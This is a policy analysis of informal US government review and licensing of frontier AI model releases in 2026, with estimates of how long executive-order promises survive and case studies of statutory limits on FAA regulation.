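The Commerce Department acted first, imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June. Four days later, the Brennan Center (2026) called the measure a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" and explained that Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Customers were already using Fable 5, so the department was withdrawing a model from sale. The measure's effect resembled that of a power to halt, although in law it was a licence requirement for foreign users. The controls were still in place when Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, so they lasted at least eleven days before the government lifted them.

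OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) quotes the best first-hand evidence of a government hold, which comes from this launch. OpenAI wrote that it had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities, and that "at their request" it was starting with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. Altman posted that this was "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

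The accounts differ on who picked the partners. OpenAI said only that their participation "has been shared with the government". PYMNTS described them as partners that the administration had approved. Officials who see a list have a chance to object, but they may not have used it.

In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter as saying that the administration was now using a programme called Gold Eagle to decide which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that the two developers had previously made that choice themselves. Anthropic controlled access to its Mythos cybersecurity model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. According to CNBC's sources, the government now had to approve the partner lists for both. The White House said that participation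 was voluntary.

Meanwhile, officials were working on the framework called for in the June order. At the start of July they were negotiating voluntary release standards with the companies, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). By the end of the month the text was nearly final, but *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed several open questions, including the review process, the definition of a frontier model and even whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

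The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and chose not to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Another person called it a "pre-release cooperation mechanism". The framework also includes a clause against interpreting it as restricting open models after their release.

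Several senators wrote to the administration asking for critical information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. The framework's text was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A British official, for example, could not tell from any public text whether an American company was free to send her institute a model for testing.

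### The September accord and the Clayton task force

In the autumn the White House turned from individual models to the companies' own safety procedures. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the president's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out the four commitments:

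- Each company will adopt internal controls that monitor its models in training and in use, for example for cyber and biological dangers, and that prevent them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team will check that the controls work and fix them if they don't.
- An independent external auditor will assess the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board will oversee both the team and the auditor.

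The text supports turning these steps into law, but only "over time". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took the signing to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation.

Five days later Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to report on how the government should handle AI, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). If the 120 days run from that date, the report is due around 12 February 2027. The force also asked the president's science advisers for a study of cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

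Accounts of the Super Intelligence Force's charter describe a body that reviews and recommends, with no stated power to approve or block a model. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that one of its tasks is to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round a model's safeguards, which would be a form of notification. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the force is also to recommend ways to strengthen the government's response under its existing authorities. Those include the export statute that the Commerce Department used in June, so the force could still recommend that another agency block a model.

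Clayton's public remarks could support either reading. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* quotes him comparing AI to aviation, where the country "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The government did this partly through licences, including the certificates for new aircraft that *Certified Safe* took as its model. Clayton probably meant something looser, since in the same interview he rejected a pause in development and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could already deal with harms from AI. Yet when his task force told the companies to report incidents, it also warned them that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

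The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November to work with Clayton. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that it targets foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse American AI. This work has little to do with approving releases.

On 3 December Clayton's group and the companies met and agreed on dates. By the end of 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce how it will put the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives these dates but no penalty for missing them. Semafor, as quoted in Political Wire's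 *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), nevertheless wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement.

None of these commitments requires a company to get official approval before releasing a model. A company that kept all of them could still sell a model its auditor was not satisfied with. But the government helped set the timetable, and if officials later asked a company to hold back a model until its auditor was satisfied, the accord would be a natural starting point.

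The table applies the four questions to each measure.

| Measure | Can the government delay a release? | Does it set the standard? | Does refusal carry a penalty? | Does it choose who gets access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | It stopped sales already under way | Yes, case by case | Yes, under export law | Yes, by nationality |
| Request over GPT-5.6 (June to July) | Yes, for twelve days | Unstated | None stated | Disputed; OpenAI at least shared its list |
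| Gold Eagle (July) | Only for partners who need approval | Unstated | None stated | Yes, according to CNBC's two sources |
| Unpublished framework (August) | Up to 30 days under the June order | Yes, through classified tests | None stated | Together with the developer |
| Accord (September) | No | The companies set it together | None | No |

### Does the label fit?

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, published the fullest argument that the voluntary review works like a licence. In it, Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but claims that the steps together amount to one. On the political right, Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, had already reached that conclusion. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, he called the June order "a de facto involuntary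 licensing/preapproval regime" and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof.

The White House and its defenders reply that taking part is voluntary, that no law punishes a company for staying out, that the review covers only models' hacking abilities, and that the delays are short. Sacks argued in June that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 would let companies comply without delaying their releases.

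OpenAI's wait was short, but a company can need permission even if it gets it quickly. A better test is what OpenAI would have done on 8 July if nobody in the government had replied. Altman had written that the company was working with the government to reach general availability as fast as it could, which suggests that it would have kept waiting. The whole process can also take longer than the 30-day limit, because the June order sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered.

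The order's narrow scope is a better defence. Sacks said that it was meant for models that make a real jump in hacking ability, as Mythos did, and not for routine updates. If officials kept to that, most releases would not be reviewed, and "licensing for frontier AI" would be an exaggeration. How many models are reviewed will depend on how officials measure a jump. If the threshold is fixed near Mythos's level, every new frontier model will eventually cross it as the field advances, but few will if officials keep raising it. The threshold is classified, so the public can't check which approach they have chosen.

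Besides objecting to the secrecy of the standards, Ball wrote that nobody knew what a company had to do to "get licensed", and that the administration itself did not seem to know. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, made a similar criticism to Politico. PYMNTS quotes him as calling it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" and reports that he blamed a lack of preparation and of expert staff.

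A system without standards is arguably not licensing, since a licence normally has conditions that an applicant can read and meet. The developer still has to wait for a decision without knowing how to get a favourable one. The August framework may have supplied the missing standard, and officials could publish part of it without revealing the tests. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes that they keep the benchmarks classified but publish a rough screen, based on computing power or capabilities, so that developers would know whether they were under review.

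The two sides disagree most about the penalty for refusal. Just Security argued on 9 June that the administration could not lawfully create a permitting process without a statute, and that any attempt would be "immediately frustrated by the courts". Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic its letter, which cited a statute. The department lifted the controls before any court ruled. OpenAI received only a request, so it had no order to challenge. The legal argument may well be right, but it protects a developer only if the government issues an order and the developer is willing to challenge it in court.

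Conner thinks OpenAI consented out of fear. He calls the export controls "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models" and thinks OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to its rival two weeks before. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had also seen the government turn on Anthropic over its terms for classified work, and had signed its own Pentagon contract the next day. The timing fits Conner's explanation, but it would also fit if OpenAI thought the government's worries were reasonable, or simply decided it would rather accept the twelve days than quarrel with an important customer.

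Conner also writes that the administration is punishing companies for not complying with its requests, but he has less evidence for this. The framework did not exist on 12 June, so Anthropic can't have been punished for refusing to join it. Ball, a critic of the policy, attributes the letter to security fears. The episode proves that the government can take a model off the market at short notice, which is enough to frighten a competitor, but not that officials would do so to a company that had only declined a review.

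The government could also penalise a company less publicly by ending its contracts. A presidential memorandum on AI in national security lets agencies do this when a company's conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policy, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*. But the listed conduct includes censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. An official would have to stretch the memorandum's meaning to use it against a company that had only skipped a voluntary test.

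The clearest evidence of whether a voluntary review works like a licence would come from a developer that openly refused a request and released its model on schedule. The argument that the review is de facto licensing would be much weaker if the government then took no action, but few people would still call the review voluntary if the Commerce Department sent the developer a letter the same week.

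On access, the critics have a fairly good case. Under the June order, officials and developers already choose the trusted partners together, so the arrangement CNBC describes for Gold Eagle would extend a policy the White House had publicly adopted. CNBC's account still relies on two anonymous sources whom the White House contradicts. If the sources are right, the arrangement is in one respect more intrusive than most licensing, since an aviation regulator certifies an airliner without telling the manufacturer which airlines may buy it.

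The evidence suggests that the voluntary review worked like a licence for part of the summer. In June and July the government stopped or delayed releases by two leading developers without a published standard, and one of them said that it had wanted to launch but was waiting at the government's request. In effect, the June promise failed for those weeks. But two cases in a month do not amount to a system, and they do not show that every frontier model since then has needed the same permission. The autumn measures point towards audits and incident reports, and none of them requires approval.

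Conner calls the administration's actions a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. The actions contradict Sacks's public explanation of the disclaimer, but they do not legally contradict the disclaimer itself, because the Commerce Department relied on another law.

### How long an informal system can last

A secret, informal review may be less stable than either a statute or no review at all. A statute stays in force until Congress changes it, and companies get used to its demands. With no review, officials can't misuse power over releases, and the arrangement can last until something goes wrong. An informal review lacks the protection of a statute but still gives officials a power over releases that people can dispute.

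Suppose that the imaginary company from earlier finishes its model and hears from a friendly official that the White House would like it to wait. The company can't show that it meets the standard, because it hasn't seen the standard. If a rival gets clearance in five days and the company waits forty, it will suspect favouritism whether or not there was any. The Center for American Progress describes two worse possibilities, without alleging that either has happened. A president might hold up one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested, or name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic one. Because the rules are secret, officials would struggle to disprove such an allegation, and a single credible leak could lead companies that now keep quiet to lobby for written rules.

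Secrecy also makes a review harder to defend if something goes wrong. If someone later uses a reviewed model to attack a hospital, the officials who cleared it will share the blame, whereas a government that had never looked at the model could blame the developer. The officials may also be unable to say what they checked. The natural solution would be a formal approval process with public criteria.

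The arrangement also depends on a few people, because no statute requires their successors to continue it. According to horizonlaunchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, reportedly pushed for the voluntary approach. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order, has a few dozen staff and has lost some who worked on AI.

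Congress may also intervene. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, and Engadget expects them to investigate the companies' dealings over the past two years. Conner had urged the next Congress to make hearings on the review its top priority if the current one refused to hold any. He wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, rather than turn the review into a licence. That power would be subject to public disclosure, review by the courts and possibly an override by Congress, safeguards that Anthropic did not have in June. The FRONTIER Act now before Congress relies on risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring. So even if the informal system collapses, something milder than a licence could replace it.

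The counterargument is that an informal system is easier to drop. Ending it would take no act of Congress or rulemaking, and no licensing agency depends on it for staff and budget. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models within weeks and cleared GPT-5.6 in twelve days. By the autumn its public effort had moved to an accord with no approval step. Someone who mainly fears permanent licensing might prefer a few improvised holds to a statute, because a licensing office created by law could remain in place under several presidents who disliked it.

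This is a good reason to expect that any particular hold will be brief. It is a weaker reason to expect the practice itself to end, because officials can resume it as easily as they dropped it. They needed only one letter to stop Anthropic and one request to delay OpenAI, and no court has ruled either unlawful. A few quiet months are weak evidence that the practice has ended. A published rule with a deadline would be better evidence, even if it imposed a new duty, because a developer could hold officials to it. The report due in February could lead to such a rule, since the charter covers both whether incident reporting should be compulsory and what standards advanced models should meet.

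## How long executive orders and statutes last

The June disclaimer can stay on the books regardless of what officials do. Political scientists have measured how long thousands of other orders and laws stayed on the books, and their figures give a rough estimate for the disclaimer. This section first explains why a government may later do something it sincerely promised not to do.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

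*Rules Rather than Discretion*, a 1977 paper by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, sets out the problem and gives a flood plain as one example. The government would prefer that nobody lived there, so it announces that it won't build levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are standing, the government will protect them rather than let them flood. So they build on the plain, and the government builds the levees. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later, and everyone can work that out in advance.

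A promise not to license AI has the same weakness. A government that wants companies to build data centres at home benefits from promising that they will never need a licence. Once the data centres exist, the companies can't easily move them. If a model then helps someone shut down a hospital network, the government has a strong reason to require licences and less investment to lose by doing so. Even if the officials were sincere in 2026 and their aims haven't changed, they would choose differently in the new situation. A company that foresees this will discount the promise from the start.

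In a simple model, a government keeps its promise not to require a licence as long as breaking it would do the government more harm, through lost trust, lost future investment and political trouble, than it would gain from licensing. An attack can raise that gain overnight, so a promise will last only if breaking it would do the government great harm. Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are slow and difficult to change except in an emergency. That exception is a problem for promises against AI licensing, because companies would most need the promise to hold in an emergency.

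American law does little to raise C. In 1867 Mississippi sold a company the right to run a lottery for 25 years. A new state constitution soon banned lotteries, and the company argued that this broke its contract. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880) the Supreme Court sided with the state, because no legislature can bargain away its successors' power to protect public health and morals. Congress can write "no later Congress may repeal this" into a statute, but under the orthodox view the next Congress can repeal the statute anyway.

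Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule disputed that view in *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002), arguing that it has no good basis in the Constitution and that a legislature should be free to bind its successors, for example by requiring a supermajority for repeal. Courts have not adopted their position. Even if they did, it would not protect the June disclaimer, because the order has no provision meant to bind a later president.

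### What makes policies stick anyway

Most laws outlive the politicians who passed them, largely because they are hard to repeal. A repeal needs the approval of the House, the Senate and usually the president, and opponents can stop it at any of these stages. Ragusa adds in *Undoing Past Policies* that a repeal gives its sponsors little to bargain with. Sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms and trade votes until they have a majority, but a straight repeal offers only a choice between the current law and the situation before it. He and Nathaniel Birkhead sorted sixty years of bills into five types and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber.

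Laws also create their own defenders. Intel stood to receive an estimated $8.5 billion under the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, so it had far more reason to fight for that law than any taxpayer had to fight against it. Patashnik's *Repeal-Proofing the Biden Administration* urged Democrats to consider durability as well as passage through Congress when they design a policy. His earlier book *Reforms at Risk* (2008) cites airline deregulation as a success. Airlines rebuilt their networks around the new rules, and soon hardly anyone in the industry could have gone back. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), by Daryl Levinson and Benjamin Sachs, treats such effects as a form of entrenchment, because politicians can protect a policy by changing who holds power and what those people want, without making repeal legally harder.

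These defences can fail. When the Republican Congress took office in 2025, Ragusa thought the clean-energy subsidies in the Inflation Reduction Act had a good chance of surviving, partly because many of the factories they supported were in Republican districts. That July, Congress ended many of the tax credits early.

The June disclaimer is less protected than those subsidies were, because a president can remove it alone and nobody receives money under it. It does have organised beneficiaries, as Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks showed when they stopped the first signing in May. But companies have probably built few, if any, data centres because of section 3(c), since the clause leaves other licensing powers untouched and customers are already queuing for the models.

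### How often presidents revoke orders

Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, examined revocations of executive orders between 1937 and 2013 with survival analysis. Medical researchers use this method to estimate how long patients live after an operation, and it includes data from patients who are still alive when the study ends. Thrower treated revocation as death and asked which features of an order, and which later political conditions, changed the risk of revocation.

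About a quarter of the orders had been revoked by 2013. Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke* puts the risk 20 per cent lower for orders issued while the other party controlled Congress, and 30 per cent lower for orders resting on a recent statute, though it is a set of student notes and so a weak source for exact figures. The suggested reason for the first effect is that a president facing a hostile Congress writes more moderate orders, which a successor has less reason to undo. Trump had a Republican Congress in June 2026, so his order lacks that advantage.

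*Between Two Fires*, a later manuscript on the same subject, is more useful for a calculation because it gives a yearly rate. It follows 2,951 orders from 1955 to 2013, leaving out ceremonial ones such as those for new flags and medals. Presidents revoked 972 of them and substantially amended 330. In an average year, an order had a 1.1 per cent chance of being revoked.

Orders varied widely around that average. The odds of revocation were 86 per cent lower under divided government than when one party held both the White House and Congress. They fell by 83 per cent when the president's disapproval rating rose from 28 to 46 per cent, and by 56 per cent in a presidential election year. Prominent and complicated orders were more likely to change, as were those furthest from the sitting president's politics.

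After the Democratic victories of November 2026, Trump will face a hostile Congress, and these figures suggest that this will protect the order until 2029. But the explanation for the figures is that presidents fear retaliation from a Congress that dislikes the change. A Democratic majority might welcome the removal of the disclaimer, in which case Trump would have little to fear.

The figures themselves are also open to doubt. Lowande and Poznansky's *Executive Action that Lasts* corrected Thrower's 2017 data, which listed the wrong president as the revoker of 65 orders. A single order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounted for about 23 per cent of all the revocations, and his White House described the more than 360 orders it removed as obsolete or inactive. The estimated effect of divided government could be positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero, depending on which control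 variables Lowande and Poznansky included. *Between Two Fires* uses a different statistical model and a shorter period, but it draws on the same official tables of orders, so some of the same doubts apply to its precise percentages.

The finding that held up best was that an order is more likely to be revoked when the president who inherits it disagrees politically with the one who issued it. This fits the record of recent presidents, all of whom have revoked orders, especially in their first year (Thrower 2025, *Trump's executive orders can make change*). George W. Bush revoked 25 of Bill Clinton's orders in his first year, Barack Obama revoked nine of Bush's in 2009, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. On 20 January 2025, a single Trump order revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, including the order on AI. The risk of revocation is therefore small in most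 years and much larger just after the White House changes parties.

### How often Congress undoes its laws

Studies of statutes measure different things, which affects how their results compare. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined how soon Congress amends significant laws. Laws passed by diverse coalitions were less durable than those passed by strong, unified ones. Divided government and disagreement between the House and Senate at the time of passage also affected the risk of amendment. Maltzman and Shipan argue that a unified coalition can write a law in a way that protects its preferences from later change.

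Ragusa studied repeals and reached a different conclusion about divided government. According to LegBranch's *The Likelihood of “Repealing Health Care”* (2010), he took a standard list of landmark laws from 1951 to 2006 and used a legal database to find every formal repeal of their provisions. Laws passed under divided government lasted longer, but the difference appeared only when he followed them for long enough. Both findings could be right, because a compromise may need frequent amendments to fix problems without either party disliking it enough to repeal it.

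He counted a law as repealed if it lost even one major provision. By that definition, Good Authority reported, the risk of repeal rose for the first ten years after enactment and peaked at 13 per cent. He and Birkhead also found in later work that repeals are most likely within ten years of passage, and that the risk drops sharply once people and organisations have grown used to a law.

Ragusa and Birkhead also compiled a list of major repeals from 1877 to 2012. LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015) reports that repeals come in bursts, when an ideologically united party wins Congress after a long time out of power. Tax laws and wartime laws are repealed most often. The Republican majority of 1995 had waited decades, and Ragusa and Birkhead estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in its unity raised the probability of repeal by 208 per cent. For a party that had controlled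 both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. They found little evidence that Congress repeals laws because the laws work badly.

These results suggest that if Congress banned AI licensing by statute, the main danger to the ban would be a united opposition party returning to power within ten years. In the meantime, a president's veto or the Senate's rules could still protect it.

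### The odds for the June disclaimer

The hazard rate, h, is the chance that a promise still standing at the start of a year is undone during that year. If it stays the same every year, the chance that the promise survives t years is

(1 − h)^t.

A promise with an annual hazard rate of 10 per cent has a 90 per cent chance of lasting one year, an 81 per cent chance of lasting two, and about a 59 per cent chance of lasting five.

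Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about 2.64 years before the next president takes office on 20 January 2029. At the average revocation rate in *Between Two Fires*, 1.1 per cent a year, the chance that the disclaimer is still in force on that date is 0.989^2.64, or about 97 per cent. The chance that it lasts five years, until June 2031, is 0.989^5, or about 95 per cent. Presidents substantially amended about a third as many orders as they revoked. Counting those amendments would raise the annual rate to roughly 1.5 per cent and lower the two chances to 96 and 93 per cent. The higher rate slightly overstates the risk, since an amendment elsewhere in the order could leave the disclaimer unchanged.

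The 97 per cent figure is fairly believable. Until January 2029 only Trump, or Congress by statute, can remove the disclaimer, and presidents seldom revoke their own recent orders. The five-year figure is much less believable, because the June order is prominent and contested, and its first five years include a change of president. The 1.1 per cent annual rate is an average that includes decades in which orders had been forgotten, and at that rate half of all orders would still stand after 63 years.

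Lowande and Poznansky offer a better basis for judging what happens after January 2029. They modelled whether each of the 6,373 non-ceremonial orders in their data was revoked in the next full presidential term. This order was signed while the president's party held Congress. For such an order, their simplest model implies that a next president with a friendly Congress would pose a revocation risk of about 8 per cent if from the same party and 28 per cent if from the other party. With a hostile Congress, the risk would be about 15 per cent for a president from the same party and 19 per cent for one from the other party. Party has a smaller effect in the version with control variables, where an opposing president with a friendly Congress multiplies the odds of revocation by 2.3, compared with 4.3 in the simplest model.

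Most of those 6,373 orders were more obscure than the June order. Executive orders on state secrets are a closer comparison, because they also direct the security agencies and attract political attention. Lowande and Poznansky name five presidents who, early in their terms, replaced the secrecy order of a predecessor from the other party: Eisenhower, Carter, Reagan, Clinton and Obama. The presidency changed parties ten times from 1953 to 2021, so on this small sample, a new president from the other party replaces such an order about half the time.

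The table combines each of these risks with the 97 per cent chance of reaching January 2029. It counts any revocation in the following term as happening before June 2031, which slightly overstates the risk. The last row shows the result if the disclaimer were a major provision of a landmark statute, with a yearly risk that rises linearly from 1.3 per cent in the first year to Ragusa's 13 per cent in the tenth.

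| Reference class | Still on the books in January 2029 | Still on the books in June 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| All non-ceremonial orders, average yearly risk | 97% | 95% |
| Next president from the same party, friendly Congress | 97% | 89% |
| Next president from the other party, friendly Congress | 97% | 70% |
| Secrecy orders after a change of party | 97% | 49% |
| Major provision of a landmark statute | 94% | 82% |

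The statute row is lower than the first row, but this does not show that orders outlast laws. Ragusa counted the loss of any major provision in the most important laws of half a century, while the average for orders includes hundreds of politically unimportant ones. If the 13 per cent is a rate per two-year Congress rather than per year, the peak yearly rate is about 7 per cent, and a statutory disclaimer would be more likely to survive than the table suggests.

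Assuming each party has an even chance of winning the presidency in 2028 and the winner has a friendly Congress, the disclaimer has about a 79 per cent chance of lasting until June 2031 if an opposing president treats it like an ordinary order, and about a 69 per cent chance if he treats it like a secrecy order. An estimate of 65 to 80 per cent seems fair. Counting only orders on the oversight of frontier AI would give a lower estimate, because Biden's lasted less than fifteen months, but a single revocation is not enough to establish a rate.

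All these figures measure formal survival, which can give companies very little idea of what the government will do. Obama's order to close the prison at Guantánamo Bay remained in force for the rest of his presidency, but the prison stayed open, partly because Congress restricted funding for moving prisoners. The Affordable Care Act still contains its requirement to buy health insurance, but in 2017 Congress cut the penalty for ignoring it to zero. The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under another law when the disclaimer was only ten days old, and every calculation here would count the disclaimer as still in force that day.

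The disclaimer may stay formally in force for a long time partly because it is weak. A president who wants to hold back a model can use a letter or a telephone call and leave section 3(c) in place, so he has no reason to accept the political damage of deleting it. A successor who wants a compulsory review is more likely to replace the whole order, which would remove the disclaimer along with the voluntary scheme. A new president might also revoke the order to claim credit for a fresh start, but copy the disclaimer into his own version.

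### What forecasters expected

Prediction markets have covered new rules for AI rather than what will happen to the disclaimer. The closest is Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026), where people bet with play money. On 17 June, five days after the letter to Anthropic, its price implied a 35 per cent chance.

The market resolves to "yes" only if Congress enacts a new statute, or a federal agency publishes a final, binding rule in the Federal Register, between 16 June and 31 December 2026. The statute or rule must specifically regulate models with hacking or biological abilities like those of Claude Mythos 5, require vetting or tests before their release, or set up a licensing system for them. Voluntary frameworks, draft rules, executive orders, state laws and individual enforcement actions don't count, and the terms exclude the June export directive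 by name.

These terms don't match the question of a licence exactly, since a law that only required safety tests would count as "yes", while a series of private letters that stopped every new model would count as "no". One participant who bet against the proposition put its chance at 15 to 18 per cent, because a final rule by December would have needed a published draft by about June and he saw none. He put the chance of a new statute at about 3 per cent. With less than a month left and no such law in force, "no" looks very likely.

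*Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models*, an older question on Manifold copied from the forecasting site Metaculus, asked whether this would happen before 2026. In June 2025 the price stood at 21 per cent, though few people were trading in either market. Neither government introduced such a licence in time, but that doesn't prove the price was too high, because an event with a 21 per cent chance fails to happen about four times in five.

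## Statutory bans on regulation: model aircraft, private spaceflight and dietary supplements

Three American cases help explain why some promises last and others don't, which average survival rates can't do. In each case, Congress restrained an agency by statute, the strongest of the four kinds of promise. It limited regulation of dietary supplements in 1994, private human spaceflight in 2004, and model aircraft flown by hobbyists in 2012. The model aircraft ban lasted less than seven years, while the other two restraints are still law as of December 2026.

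### Model aircraft

For decades the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) left model aircraft hobbyists alone, apart from publishing voluntary safety suggestions in 1981. When it imposed rules on commercial drones in 2007, it kept the suggestions voluntary for people who flew for fun. But by 2011 it was drafting a broader rule on small unmanned aircraft, and hobbyists worried that it would cover them too.

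The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the national club for model aircraft flyers, asked Congress for protection from regulation. Its members sent more than 90,000 letters in a year, according to Hanson (2012) in *AMA in Action*, a column in the club's magazine. Congress granted the protection in section 336 of a $63 billion aviation funding act, which President Obama signed on 14 February 2012. Under that section, the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft" if the flight met certain conditions. The owner had to fly for recreation, keep the aircraft in sight and out of the way of manned aircraft, and warn any airport within five miles. The aircraft normally had to weigh no more than 55 pounds. The owner also had to follow the safety guidelines of a nationwide hobby organisation, which in practice meant the Academy. A separate clause preserved the FAA's power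 to act against anyone who endangered other aircraft.

In effect, Congress let a club regulate its own hobby. This made sense while most people who flew model aircraft belonged to clubs, but cheap camera drones soon brought in buyers who had never heard of the Academy. In June 2014 the FAA (2014) published its interpretation of section 336 because many people had asked what it covered. Pilots reported 238 drone sightings to the agency in 2014 and more than 650 in 2015 by early August. These reports are weak evidence of danger, since a pilot at speed can easily mistake a bird or a balloon for a drone. The Academy reviewed 764 of them and found that only 27 described a near miss. National Law Review's *Model Aircraft Registration Rule Shot Down DC Circuit* attributes the registration rule that followed to fears that "hundreds of thousands" of new drones would take off over the holidays.

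In December 2015 the FAA ordered owners of small drones to register. They had to give their names and addresses, pay $5 and mark each aircraft with a number. The rule was very mild, although an owner who ignored it risked up to three years in prison.

John Taylor, a hobbyist from the Washington area, sued and argued the case himself. The FAA argued that older statutes already required every "aircraft" to register, so it was only ending its past leniency towards hobbyists, and that the 2012 act aimed to improve aviation safety. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected both arguments on 19 May 2017 in *Taylor v. Huerta*. Kavanaugh (2017), who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote that "statutory interpretation does not get much simpler". He held that the rule created new duties and penalties for people who had never had to deal with the agency, and that the act's general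 aim could not override its plain prohibition.

The FAA had tried to rely on an older law for its authority, as the June disclaimer would allow, but a statutory ban stopped it. Taylor also challenged flight restrictions around Washington, but he lost that half of his case because he filed more than two months after the deadline. The court therefore did not consider whether those restrictions also violated the ban.

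Kavanaugh had noted that Congress was always free to repeal the prohibition. By then about 820,000 people had registered, and Congress didn't want to lose the register. A clause in the annual defence act (quoted in full by Rupprecht Law) restored the rule on 12 December 2017. The ruling had held for less than seven months, as the D.C. Circuit (2018) recalled when it decided Taylor's second case the following summer.

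Section 336 stayed in force for another ten months alongside the rule it had once blocked. In autumn 2017 investigators were also examining the first confirmed collision between a drone and a manned aircraft in the United States. A hobbyist near New York had flown his drone out of sight and hit an Army helicopter, which landed safely with a damaged rotor. Commercial drone companies also wanted hobbyists under common rules, partly so that every drone in the air could identify itself. In October 2018 Congress repealed section 336 in a new aviation act and required recreational flyers to pass a safety test. The FAA's *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft; Withdrawal* (2019) then cancelled the 2014 interpretation because the section had been repealed.

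The ban remained law for six years and eight months. It was effective for the first three years and ten months, until the registration rule, and again for the few months that Taylor's victory lasted.

### People aboard spacecraft

In 2004 a small aircraft company, Scaled Composites, flew the first privately built spacecraft with a pilot on board. The private spaceflight industry then consisted of a few test flights. The U.S. Congress' *Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004* (2004) gave the FAA power to make rules for the safety of crew and passengers, but withheld most of it for eight years. During that time, such rules had to be "limited to restricting or prohibiting design features or operating practices" that had already caused a serious injury, a death or a dangerous close call on a commercial flight. In place of broader safety rules, the Act requires companies to tell passengers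 in writing about the risks and that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and passengers must consent in writing.

The act gave people on the ground much more protection. A company needs an FAA licence or permit to launch, and the act barred officials from waiving this requirement for a flight with anyone aboard. The agency also kept its power to protect the public, property and national security. So private spaceflight has always needed a licence, and the ban only limits the reasons for which the agency can set conditions.

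Supporters defended this split in the House debate of 19 November 2004 (*Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004*, Congressional Record, 2004). Sherwood Boehlert, who chaired the Science Committee, called the FAA's authority to prevent harm to third parties "unlimited". He described the people on board as "visionaries and daredevils and adventurers" who flew at their own risk, and thought it silly to regulate a craft that had flown three times as if it were a Boeing 747. Dana Rohrabacher, the bill's sponsor, warned that too many rules would strangle the industry "in its crib" or drive it abroad.

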